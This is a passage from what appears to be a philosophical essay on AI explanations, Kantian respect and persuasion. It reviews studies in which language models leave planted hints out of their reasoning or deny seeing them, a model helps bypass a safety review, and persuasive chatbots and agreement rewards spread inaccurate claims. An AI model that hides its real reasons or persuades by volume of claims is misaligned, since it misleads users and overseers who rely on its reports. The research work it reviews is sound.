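Kantians can turn this difference into a general objection. Internalization happens in the listener, and psychologists value it largely for its effects. Respect, however, limits what a speaker may do, whatever happens in the listener afterwards. Racine, Kusch and colleagues (2021) find a similar division between disciplines in *Making autonomy an instrument*. Psychologists have described autonomy as a goal of human development, while writers on ethics and politics have connected it with people's right to have their decisions respected.

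How Deci and Ryan chose their list of needs supports the objection. They exclude power and acquisitiveness because many people are psychologically healthy without much of either. Different evidence could in principle have led them to exclude autonomy too.

The Association for Psychological Science's *Supporting Patient Autonomy Is Critical to Improving Health* reports a meta-analysis of 184 data sets in which patients tended to feel more autonomous, competent and connected to others when their autonomy was respected. Doctors would owe their patients honesty even without this correlation.

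Korsgaard's point about adding up kept promises applies here too. If the invented stroke figure led 40 of every 100 users to value their records, and the honest message led only 30 to do so, a company that cared only about internalization should send everyone the invented figure.

The best reply is that Deci and Ryan never say internalization is all that matters, and much of their advice to health professionals is about conduct. Doctors should explain the link between tobacco and heart disease calmly, to inform the patient's choice rather than scare them into stopping. They should also accept the patient's decision, and when they say that the choice belongs to patients, they should "truly believe that it is up to the patients". A company that followed this advice wouldn't invent a figure about strokes, and it would leave Ruth alone after she refused. On this reading, autonomy support and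 Kantian respect lead to the same verdict on both versions.

This is a fair account of what Deci and Ryan recommend, but it's less clear that their theory explains why a speaker should follow their advice when insincerity would work better. They connect sincerity with its effects, since a doctor's tone of voice and emotions can make the same words sound supportive or controlling. The assistant's messages are written, so no tone of voice can reveal that the staff are insincere. If the company could pretend perfectly to accept refusals, this argument for sincerity would no longer apply. Deci and Ryan also note that biomedical ethics calls for promoting patients' autonomy, which is a moral reason to be sincere that experiments on motivation could not have established.

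The reply works better if the two standards serve different purposes. The company can use the Kantian conditions to rule out false and selective messages, and then use research on motivation to choose among the honest ones. It might test whether people prefer daily or weekly readings, or whether Ruth should have a chance to name her own reason first. Kantians need this research too, because they care whether people have a real opportunity to refuse. The staff may sincerely mean "It's your decision", but if half the users take the message as an order from their doctor, the staff need to rewrite it.

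## Whether an AI system's explanation states its real reasons

The staff who wrote to Ruth about her blood pressure knew which reasons they had chosen and which they had left out. Nobody makes that choice for many AI explanations, because the system writes the explanation itself. Suppose a bank assesses loan applications with a large language model, the kind of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The model recommends refusing Tomasz's application and adds, "The applicant's income leaves little room for the repayments." That is true, and a loan officer would consider it a sensible reason to refuse. But when a clerk resubmits the application with only the postcode changed, the model approves it.

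The explanation is plausible, meaning that people find it convincing and might have written it themselves, but it isn't faithful, because it leaves out the postcode. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) describes the explanations that language models write about their own output as "highly plausible, questionably faithful".

### How an answer and its explanation come apart

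A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text from the text so far. When someone asks why it gave an answer, it predicts what a good explanation would look like from the text so far, which includes that answer. It doesn't use a record of the calculation that produced the answer. Herrewijnen and colleagues therefore doubt that such explanations come from anything like introspection.

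People have a similar weakness. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) mentions research in which experimenters secretly changed the outcome of people's choices, and people still gave convincing reasons for what they had supposedly chosen.

An obvious remedy is to have the model reason before it answers, which makes it possible, but not certain, that the reasoning produces the answer. Engineers call this written reasoning a chain of thought, and developers now train "reasoning models" to write a long one before every answer. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), researchers could often predict a model's answer from its internal activity before it had written any reasoning. Altering that activity changed the answer, so the activity helped cause it. When the researchers pushed models towards a wrong answer, the written reasoning sometimes contained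 invented facts that would have supported that answer, and sometimes true facts that didn't support it.

Asking a model for its reasons before its answer can also change the answer. In an experiment about affordable housing, *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) found that doing so changed between a fifth and more than a third of the models' main choices. If the clerk reruns Tomasz's application with the instruction "Explain your reasoning first", the system may reach a different decision and explain that one instead of the original.

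### Planting a hint

Researchers can't observe a model's real reasons directly, so they set up cases where they already know one cause of its answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes a study in which Turpin and colleagues (2023) added misleading features to questions, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The features changed the models' answers, but the models didn't mention the features in their explanations.

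In most later tests, researchers ask a model a question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a different answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, they check whether its explanation mentions the hint. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) similarly defines an explanation as faithful if it mentions a change to the question when that change altered the decision, and not otherwise. In its example, adding the word "secretly" to a story about Jordan changes a model's judgment of Jordan from a generous colleague to someone who wants the credit, so a faithful explanation would mention the secrecy.

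*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) uses a more everyday case. The researchers took posts from an online forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, and kept only those whose authors the community had judged to be in the wrong. When they added the sentence "An expert thinks the author is not in the wrong", a small model changed its verdict on some posts. Suppose the model then explained that the author had been under a lot of stress. That might be a fair point, but the model had also read about the stress when it first judged the author to be in the wrong, so the stress alone would not explain the change.

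In 2025, Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic applied the method to reasoning models, using six kinds of hint. By Young's account, when a hint changed the answer, the reasoning of Anthropic's own Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25% of the time, and that of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, 39% of the time. Unfaithful chains of thought tended to be longer than faithful ones. When models that had learned in training to exploit hints more often did so, their reasoning mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time.

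Young repeated the test on 12 models that anyone can download. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions with and without hints that pointed to a wrong answer. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases, and another model judged that their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models did not reliably acknowledge hints more often than smaller ones.

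These figures are much higher than Anthropic's, but they don't show that models have become more candid. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in Anthropic's study and 74.8% in Young's, but Young's hints were blunter, the judge may have accepted vaguer acknowledgements, and the developers may have updated the model in between. The average rose further, to 82.6%, when Young scored the replies by searching for keywords first and asking a panel of three models about the remaining cases. One model's score went from 68.3% to 98.9%. A faithfulness percentage therefore means little unless we know how the researchers phrased the hints and scored the replies.

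A second paper, Young's *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), separates the reasoning from the final answer, the part users are most likely to read. The table combines results from both papers for the five hints that consisted of added text.

| What the hint told the model | Reasoning acknowledged the hint | Hint words in the reasoning but not in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| It had picked this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 72.2% |
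| A Stanford professor believed this answer | 53.9% | 38.7% |
| Data tags marked this answer as correct | 69.9% | 55.4% |
| The automatic grader expected this answer | 77.7% | 56.2% |
| Someone had got this answer by unauthorised access | 79.4% | 62.7% |

In 55.4% of cases across all the hints, the reasoning contained words related to the hint but the answer did not. Both contained them in 32.4% of cases, and neither did in 11.8%. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B followed a hint 819 times, and none of those answers contained a hint-related word.

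The last column calls for caution because the search words included "source", "evaluation" and "consistent", which can turn up in thousands of words of reasoning for unrelated reasons. The questions also told the models to select exactly one answer and didn't ask for an explanation, so some answers may have left out the hint just because they were short. Young suspects that the omissions are more a side effect of training than deliberate deception, since developers often reward models only for the final answer. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes earlier research in which models went beyond omission, writing "I don't see any hints in this question" and using the hint anyway.

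### Causes that nobody planted

Planted hints are artificial, and a model's explanations might be more or less faithful when nobody is trying to mislead it. Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for unfaithful reasoning on standard questions without planted hints. One warning sign is a model giving the same answer to two opposite questions. If it says yes when asked whether river A is longer than river B, and yes again when asked whether B is longer than A, its reasons for at least one answer can't be right, however sensible each set sounds alone. Reasoning models were more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

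Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tried to find the causes of odd behaviour in real conversations. Their software collects 30 responses to the same prompt and looks for something unexpected. It then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways, collects new responses to each version, and measures how often the behaviour still occurs. It collects many responses because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so a change in a single response might be due to chance.

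In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B misread a short piece of computer code in 26 out of 30 responses, giving the wrong range for some random numbers. The code called two quantities "max" and "min", but "max" wasn't the maximum. With the names changed to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only one of 30 responses. In another case, a model helped an employee secretly bypass a safety review, and an investigation traced this to a line in the model's instructions telling it to be "direct, honest, and bold". A manager who read only the model's reply would probably not have suspected that line.

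Karvonen and colleagues expect many of their own explanations to be partly wrong, and they treat only the measured effects of the edits as facts. The bank could likewise measure the postcode's effect on Tomasz's application by running it 30 times with each postcode, without having to believe anything the model wrote about itself.

The same researchers also tested whether tools for looking inside the model could help predict its behaviour without experiments. They gave a second model three tools that translate internal activity into readable descriptions, and asked it to predict which edits would change the first model's behaviour. None of the tools improved its predictions. The descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. For one tool, only 0.6% of the edits that mattered came with a statement that the feature caused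 the behaviour.

Training helped more. Models that practised predicting how edits would affect their own behaviour got better at it, even on planted hints, which their training had not included. Training them to write open-ended explanations, which is what Tomasz would want, gave mixed results. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let monitors catch misbehaving AI systems are weakening. Monitors rely partly on reading the systems' written reasoning.

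### When a sound reason is enough

Some people would say this asks too much of an explanation. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) argues that when we ask for an explanation, we want reasons that would make sense of the answer if they were true, not a record of the process that produced it. People can't inspect their own brain activity either, and we don't usually count that against their arguments.

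This is right about many questions. A student who asks why the square root of two is irrational needs a valid proof, and what went on inside the model doesn't affect whether the proof is valid. Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest using medical systems in a similar way. The model lists the evidence for and against each possible diagnosis, and the doctor assesses this as a set of arguments and makes the decision.

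They also write that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. This seems to contradict their advice, but the two claims are compatible because the doctor and Tomasz rely on different things. The doctor who checks the evidence relies on that evidence, while Tomasz would be relying on a claim about how the bank decides if he spent a year raising his income and then applied again. If the postcode was the real obstacle, he'll get a second refusal.

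So a person deciding what to do or believe, who can check the reasons offered, mostly needs those reasons to be sound. A person asking why someone did something to them also needs to know the cause. Without it, Tomasz can't tell what to change, and he can't object that his postcode is standing in for his ethnicity. The engineers also need to know the cause to fix the system.

Even when a model only gives advice, the cause of that advice can matter if the reader can't check it. Suppose a model classifies a shadow on a scan as a tumour and its explanation cites the shadow's ragged edge, but it actually based the classification on a label that one hospital prints on scans from its cancer ward. A radiologist can judge the edge directly, but a family doctor who doesn't read scans has to trust the model, and would want to know that it would have classified almost anything from that ward as a tumour.

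The Kantian disclosure condition gives much the same result for these cases. If a note under each explanation read "The system may have reached this result for some other reason," the student could ignore it because the proof would still be valid. The note would matter to Tomasz, though, because the letter presented his income as the reason the bank refused him. The letter's statements about his income were true, but the word "because", or simply the placement of those statements under a refusal, added the false claim that his income was the reason for it.

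The supervisor who brings up mix-ups because of Monday's inspection falls on the same side of this division as the student. But if the supervisor had sacked the technician over a personal grudge and given carelessness as the reason, even a truthful list of unlabelled tubes would be an evasion.

### Who is doing the explaining

A false account of one's reasons is disrespectful only if somebody gives it. Most philosophers who have written about chatbots' statements and promises attribute them to a person or a company. Löhr's *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* quotes Philip Nickel, who calls it "absurd" to hold a computer accountable for a promise, and Green and Michel, who say that language systems speak on behalf of the engineers who designed them.

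Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue in *AI assertion* that to assert something, an entity must produce outputs whose function is to describe how things are, and the people it deals with must be able to sanction it. On their account, a current model that developers have tuned for accuracy may meet the first requirement, but it fails the second because it has no interests, so losing people's trust isn't bad for it. People can still use such a model to make their own assertions by proxy.

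*LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for different reasons. It argues that speaking to someone requires understanding other minds, that this understanding requires learning causal relations, and that language models can't learn them. The last premise seems doubtful because Karvonen's models learned to predict what would happen if someone changed a prompt, although a defender could call that sophisticated pattern-matching.

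Löhr thinks the proxy view works for simple assistants and fails for more advanced ones. If you order chocolate through Amazon's Alexa and receive socks, Amazon owes you an apology. But suppose a future Alexa keeps learning from its owner, and it agrees to switch on the oven at six but you come home to a cold dinner. Amazon warned you that it would make mistakes while it learned, and its engineers neither controlled nor could have predicted this one, so Löhr thinks it would be inappropriate to blame them. Promises and statements create obligations to the person who hears them, an idea Löhr takes partly from Darwall, and here nobody seems to have that obligation to you. Löhr would prefer to broaden our notion of responsibility until it covers the chatbot. The alternative he sees is to conclude that the chatbot never promised anything and that we have no words for what it did.

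The argument shows that blame for a particular error can be hard to place. That doesn't rule out holding the company answerable, because companies, such as insurers, often take responsibility for things they neither control nor foresee. It is also unclear what the owner of the cold dinner would gain by holding Alexa responsible. Alexa can print an apology, but Butlin and Viebahn's point still applies, since nothing is at stake for it.

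On the Kantian view set out earlier, someone who addresses another person as a reasoner believes the reasons they give, accepts a refusal and listens to the reply. A chatbot can appear to accept a refusal by dropping a subject when asked, and to listen by revising its advice after an objection. People disagree about whether it believes anything, and the planted hints won't settle that question. People also give false accounts of their own motives without ceasing to be reason-givers, but others can hold them to what they said, and they can feel ashamed of it.

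In Tomasz's case it is easier to say who is speaking, because the decision and the letter are both the bank's. If the bank pastes in a paragraph that the model wrote, the bank is telling him why it refused him. This is closer to "bullshit", in the sense that Klenk borrows from Frankfurt, than to a lie, because the staff may sincerely believe the paragraph but nobody at the bank has checked whether it is true. The bank could test the explanation before sending it, or say only what it can vouch for, such as which information the system received and which rules the bank requires it to follow.

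### What the bank has to tell Tomasz

Vredenburgh (2021), in *The Right to Explanation*, argues that people like Tomasz have a moral right to an explanation. The argument starts from people's interest in "informed self-advocacy", which means being able to present their interests and values to decision-makers and adjust their behaviour to the rules. This interest matters most in hierarchical institutions that people can't simply opt out of. Opaque decisions seriously threaten it because people can't contest or adapt to rules they can't discover. Vredenburgh argues that people are owed explanations because these would protect the interest without imposing too great a burden.

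The right is to "rule-based normative and causal explanations". Roughly, the bank should tell Tomasz which factors its rules count, how they lead to a decision, and what justifies counting them. A causal explanation alone might tell him that his postcode counted against him but give him no grounds to argue about it. If the bank gave only a justification, it could use the sentence about his income even if that wasn't the real reason.

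Karlan and Kugelberg reply, in *No right to an explanation*, that in most cases and for most kinds of explanation no such right exists. They reject, among other versions, a right to have a particular bureaucratic decision explained and a right based on public reason, the idea that people who exercise power owe others a justification they could accept. Their scepticism has some appeal, because there are other ways to protect applicants. A regulator could swap the postcodes on ten thousand of the bank's files and fine the bank if the results changed, and Tomasz would benefit without receiving an explanation. But the audit wouldn't tell him how to qualify for a loan next year, and being able to learn that is part of what Vredenburgh wants to protect.

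Under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, people subject to certain automated decisions can obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved". *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* notes the controversy over whether this amounts to a right to an explanation. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice largely sided with those who say it does. A mobile phone company had turned down a customer after an automated credit check, and the court held that she could ask for an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. It also held that a complex formula wouldn't be enough. The words "actually applied" require an explanation of what caused the decision, so a merely plausible paragraph about her income would not have been enough either.

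Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a separate right. It covers decisions based on the output of certain "high-risk" systems, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person thinks it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can ask whoever used the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The duty falls on the bank rather than the software, which fits the proxy view. The wording does less to ensure that the explanation is faithful. An explanation of the system's role has to describe what happened, but a bank might try to present "income" as a main element of the decision simply because the model's paragraph mentions it.

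It is also uncertain whether Tomasz can use this right yet. Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. A few days earlier, on 27 July, an amendment took effect that postponed most of the duties on high-risk systems in Chapter III of the Act, until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). The remaining provisions began to apply on 2 August as planned, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Article 86 is not in Chapter III, so on a literal reading the right already exists. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the National Law Review says the application date for those systems, including the ones used for credit assessment, has moved to December 2027. A bank could argue that until then it has no high-risk system to explain.

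Tomasz may not know that he has anything to ask about. Article 26(11) requires organisations to tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them, but Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including user/subject right entered into force* lists that duty as subject to a grace period.

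## What happens when AI explanations are designed to win agreement

Before Tomasz gets his letter, a clerk has to approve the refusal, and the clerk also reads the model's paragraph about his income. The paragraph could help the clerk notice a mistake, such as an out-of-date salary, or persuade the clerk to approve a refusal they would otherwise have questioned. The bank can't tell which is happening by counting how often clerks agree with the model, because agreement is only a good sign when the model is right.

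### Whether explanations help people reject bad advice

In early studies, people seemed to make better decisions when an AI system explained its advice, but this might simply be because the explanations made them agree with it more often. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) points out that the AI in these studies was usually much better at the task than the people were. In one study, people spotted fake reviews 51% of the time on their own and 75% of the time with the AI's help, but the AI alone did so 87% of the time, so people would have done better still by always agreeing with it.

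Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks that people and the AI did about equally well. Participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam. An AI called Marvin recommended an answer and showed how confident it was. Some participants also saw an explanation, such as highlights on the words that most influenced the recommendation. About 100 people took part in each version of each task.

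People did better with Marvin's help, but adding explanations didn't improve their accuracy further. On beer reviews, people scored 82% alone, 89% when they saw Marvin's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw an explanation. The explanations tended to help when Marvin was right. When Marvin was wrong, they lowered accuracy on the beer reviews and the LSAT but raised it on the book reviews, perhaps because most people could see the book review mistakes themselves.

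Language models usually explain their answers without being asked. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) showed 308 people hard factual questions with answers from a fictional model called Theta. Half the answers were wrong. Some answers came with an explanation, some with links to sources, and some with both.

| What came with Theta's answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
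|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links to sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

The researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, which is why the wrong answers were so popular. Explanations raised agreement with right and wrong answers alike. Links raised agreement with right answers and lowered it for wrong ones, although 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link.

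Explanations also made people less curious. Participants wanted to ask a follow-up question about two-thirds of the time when an answer came without an explanation, but about 28% of the time when it came with one, whether or not Theta was right. Kantian respect requires a speaker to consider the listener's reply, but a listener who feels satisfied may not reply.

Some participants did read critically. One of Theta's explanations put more than two-thirds of South Americans in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent. Only three explanations contained contradictions, so the size of this difference is uncertain.

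If one-sided explanations are the problem, an AI could give both sides. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested this with problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam, which the participants mostly couldn't solve. People who saw only the AI's answer accepted 60% of the right answers and 54% of the wrong ones. A one-sided explanation raised these figures to 74% and 58%. Among people who saw arguments for and against the answer, the figures were 68% and 47%, so this group was better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But each group had only 25 people, who judged four wrong answers each, so the drop from 54% to 47% amounts to about seven judgements.

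Another group, which saw the model's long written reasoning, accepted 75% of the right answers and 54% of the wrong ones. It accepted no more wrong answers than people who saw no reasoning, so Palod and colleagues' own figures don't support their conclusion that such reasoning persuades people whether or not the answer is correct.

Participants also rated how well each text helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They found the one-sided explanations helpful 83% of the time and the model's own reasoning 57% of the time. But a different model had written the one-sided explanations afterwards, so they couldn't have been a record of how the first model reached its answer.

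*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where explanations clearly helped. Participants answered LSAT questions with an AI that was right 60% of the time. Those who saw only its answers scored 48.5%, and those who also read explanations from ChatGPT-5 scored 72.5%. The explanations made people more likely to accept right answers, and also to correct wrong ones, which they did 47.5% of the time, up from 27.5%. On visual puzzles, though, explanations made people more confident but no more accurate.

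Each LSAT group had only 20 people, but the difference between tasks makes sense. A reader can check an argument about a logic question against the question itself, but a verbal description of a pattern in shapes is harder to check. That can't fully explain the results, because the explanations in Bansal's LSAT experiment did harm when Marvin was wrong. Cohen and colleagues reused expert explanations from that experiment, and those explanations helped less than ChatGPT-5's. Perhaps the newer model's explanations had more places where readers could spot a flaw.

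So an explanation is most useful to the clerk if it can be checked against the file. But the clerk can check Tomasz's income, find that the figure is correct, and still not know that the postcode made the difference.

### Explanations with nothing in them

The copying-machine experiment suggested that people sometimes comply with a request because of an empty reason. In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tested this idea with a mock-up of a diet app. Thirty people used it to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight but disliked salad, and the app recommended salad for lunch.

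One group got no explanations, and another got empty ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." A third group learned that the app used the mother's details to calculate her calorie and nutrient needs, and also saw how certain the app was. Nobody in the first group chose the salad, but four out of ten did in each of the other groups. People who read empty explanations reported about as much trust in the app as those who read real ones.

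With ten people in each group, a split of four to none could easily be luck. If the explanations made no difference, a result at least this uneven would still occur about 9% of the time. The empty explanations also had some content. One said that the mother would get the best result from the recommended meal because the algorithm had calculated it. Although the reason is worthless, the promise of a better result has some value, and all four people who chose the salad in that group said they wanted the best result for her.

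Other experiments suggest the opposite. In Spillner, Ringe and colleagues' *My, my, how can I resist you?*, people guessed whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest, and fewer of them followed the AI when it gave plausible but bogus explanations. In Nourani, Kabir and colleagues' *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (2019), people underestimated an image-recognition system's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them. In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), even real, full explanations lowered trust compared with none, possibly because they were too long or complicated. A company that wants agreement therefore can't rely on the word "because" alone and needs an explanation that looks good to its readers.

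### Good-looking reasons for false claims

In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) tested explanations that looked good but supported the wrong conclusion. Each of the 589 participants rated 20 news headlines from 1 ("Definitely False") to 5 ("Definitely True"). An AI system then told them, sometimes wrongly, whether each headline was true, and they could change their rating. Half the participants saw only the verdict, and the rest also saw an explanation by GPT-3, a language model from 2020.

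A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72 points. Adding an explanation increased these effects by 0.32 and 0.72 points, respectively. Most of the harm came from the verdict, but the explanation made it considerably worse. People who did well on a test of careful thinking were not noticeably less affected.

The paper's title comes from a different comparison, in which deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. This may be due more to the AI disagreeing with people than to the persuasive power of lies. Someone who already doubts a false headline has little room to change their rating when an honest AI agrees with them, but a deceptive AI can change it a lot.

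Danry and colleagues found that people believed false headlines 0.35 points less when a deceptive explanation didn't support its conclusion than when its argument was valid. They found no reliable difference for true headlines. Together with the contradictions about Brazil, this suggests that people can sometimes catch a faulty argument. They have much less chance of catching a false fact they can't look up.

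### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Unlike a paragraph of explanation, a chatbot can answer objections. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had nearly 77,000 people in Britain talk about politics with one of 19 language models. The researchers told the models to argue for a particular position and measured participants' agreement with it on a 100-point scale. They also varied the model's size, its training, the information it had about the user and which of eight strategies it used.

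Models told to provide facts and evidence shifted opinion the most, by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Appeals to the user's moral values did worse than that basic instruction, as did deep canvassing, a method of sympathetic listening and storytelling that Marshall objected to when human canvassers used it.

The researchers then counted the factual claims in each conversation. Each additional claim was associated with a further 0.3 points of persuasion. Across all the versions they tested, the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in how persuasive the models were.

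Rational persuasion is supposed to involve giving people information, but the information became less accurate as the amount increased. Fact-checking rated 81% of all claims as accurate. When the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts, it made more than 25 claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10, and the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. In the most persuasive set-ups, about 30% of claims were inaccurate.

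The falsehoods don't seem to have been what persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make things up, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. Among conversations with the same number of claims, those with more false ones weren't more persuasive either. False claims seem to be a by-product of making so many claims, perhaps because a model runs out of good ones.

Personal information about the user added less than half a point on average. That is reassuring for anyone worried about messages tailored to a person's weaknesses, but a chatbot can also adapt to what the user says during the conversation. If Ruth keeps mentioning her father, it might adapt its argument to that even without a personal file on her.

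The same group then compared AI with skilled people in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). The AI's opponents included four world champion debaters, who had chosen the topics and done about eight hours of paid research. The AI still shifted opinion by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Coaching the debaters with the AI that had beaten them didn't close the gap, but slowing the AI down and making it write messages as short as theirs did.

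Without those limits, the AI made about 37 factual claims in a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes. That leaves the listener less than 23 seconds per claim, including time to type a reply. Kant complained that orators win people over before they have weighed the matter, and a listener could hardly weigh 37 claims at that speed. By contrast, the supervisor who mentions mix-ups gives the technician one claim and a whole shift to consider it.

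Hackenburg and colleagues don't know why the number of claims matters. Each claim might add a little, a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that appeals to a particular listener, or people might take a long list as a sign of a strong case. These possibilities differ morally, because people who are persuaded by considering each claim are responding to reasons, while people who are impressed by the length of the list might be persuaded by claims about almost anything.

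The evidence on accuracy favours the less flattering possibilities but doesn't settle the matter. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Listeners were also very bad at noticing falsehoods, as the share of a speaker's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with listeners' feeling that the speaker had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with listeners' feeling that they had learned a lot.

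When the researchers contacted people again, typically ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had disappeared. The participants were also paid volunteers, who may be more willing than most people to spend 14 minutes arguing with a chatbot.

### When being persuaded may help the listener

Persuasion of this kind can also correct mistakes. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked over 2,000 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against the theory in three rounds of conversation. Belief in it fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was still there two months later. A professional fact-checker checked 128 of the model's claims and rated one misleading and none false.

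This comes closer to Kantian respect than the political conversations do, because the model responded to the evidence each person gave and didn't just recite its own reasons. Its claims were almost all true, and someone who stops believing a falsehood is usually better off. But the participants hadn't asked anyone to change their minds, and the social harm that worried Marshall could also occur here if a person's friends all believe the theory. Researchers have also used AI to persuade people to adopt conspiracy theories, so the method doesn't guarantee a good result.

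Health coaching is a better place to look for internalization, since coaches want people to keep going on their own. Stanford researchers tested an exercise app called *Bloom* (Jörke and colleagues, 2025) in a four-week trial with 54 people, half with an AI coach and half without. Both groups became more active, with no significant difference between them. But people with the coach came to believe more strongly that exercise was good for them, and enjoyed it more.

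If the researchers had measured only compliance, they would have concluded that the coach was useless. The change in beliefs looks more like the start of internalization. Enjoyment, though, is a sign of intrinsic motivation, and neither result shows what people did after the trial. The coach helped users make their own weekly plans, but the wider aim of being more active was built into the app.

Hackenburg and colleagues found nearly the opposite pattern in fundraising. People talked to either an AI or a professional fundraiser and could then give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a conversation about something else, the fundraisers increased donations by about 7p per person and the AI by about 21p. About four and a half months later, the researchers gave people another chance to donate and couldn't detect an effect of either conversation.

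The fundraisers and the researchers chose the goal and measured compliance. People who gave once and not again may still have accepted the reason, since someone can sincerely think that one gift is enough. But a company that looked only at the first donation would not have learned whether the reasons had a lasting effect.

### What a reward for agreement teaches

Companies can train systems to persuade without telling them how. Hackenburg and colleagues did this with a reward model, a program they trained on more than 56,000 earlier conversations to predict how much each reply would change the user's opinion. At each turn of a new conversation, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the user saw the one that the reward model scored highest.

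The score can be written very simply:

reward = predicted agreement after the reply − agreement before it

This formula gives a high score to any reason that persuades people, whether or not it is true, relevant or in the user's interests. With freely available models, the method made conversations 2.3 points more persuasive and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. The gain in persuasion was much smaller for the most advanced models. In every case, the scoring program only chose among replies the chatbot had already written, so accuracy could fall without any instruction to deceive.

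Suppose the company behind Ruth's health assistant used this method. The assistant drafts an honest message about recording her blood pressure, a selective one and a false one. The reward model predicts that 60% of users like Ruth would agree after reading the honest message, 70% after the one that doesn't mention anxiety, and 80% after the one with the invented stroke figure, so the assistant sends Ruth the false one.

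If the company rejected every message with a false claim, Ruth would get the message that leaves out the anxiety. Its reasons are all true, and the system selected it because people like her agree to it, without any employee deciding to hide anything. The company would also have to check for missing facts, which is harder because a program can compare a sentence with a source, but a person has to judge what Ruth would want to know.

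Klenk's theory fits this case better than Breakey's definition of rational manipulation, which doesn't fit easily because nobody deliberately suppressed a fact. The staff who set the system up can know that it selects messages only by whether they work.

A reward for agreement would favour good reasons to some extent, if they usually persuade people better than bad ones. People trusted Theta less when it contradicted itself and resisted deceptive explanations that didn't support their conclusions, so a system trained for agreement would learn to avoid these faults. But the reward can only improve what listeners notice. They rarely notice false claims, and they can't notice a fact that nobody has mentioned. Training for agreement could therefore produce explanations that are clear, consistent and sympathetic, but whose remaining faults are mostly those users are least able to find.

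Ordinary chatbots may have a milder form of the same problem. Developers commonly train them on people's ratings of their answers. Kim and colleagues suggest this is partly why chatbots explain so much, since people tend to prefer longer, more detailed explanations. A person who rates an answer straight away usually doesn't know yet whether the advice was good.

The experiments on reliance suggest one alternative to rewarding agreement. A developer could give people a mixture of right and wrong answers and score each explanation by how well it helps them tell the two apart. An explanation that made everyone agree with everything would score badly. This works for exam questions, where the developer knows the answers. It would be much harder to apply to Ruth's decision, because whether the record is worth the worry depends partly on her.

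### Whether the rules would catch true but selected reasons

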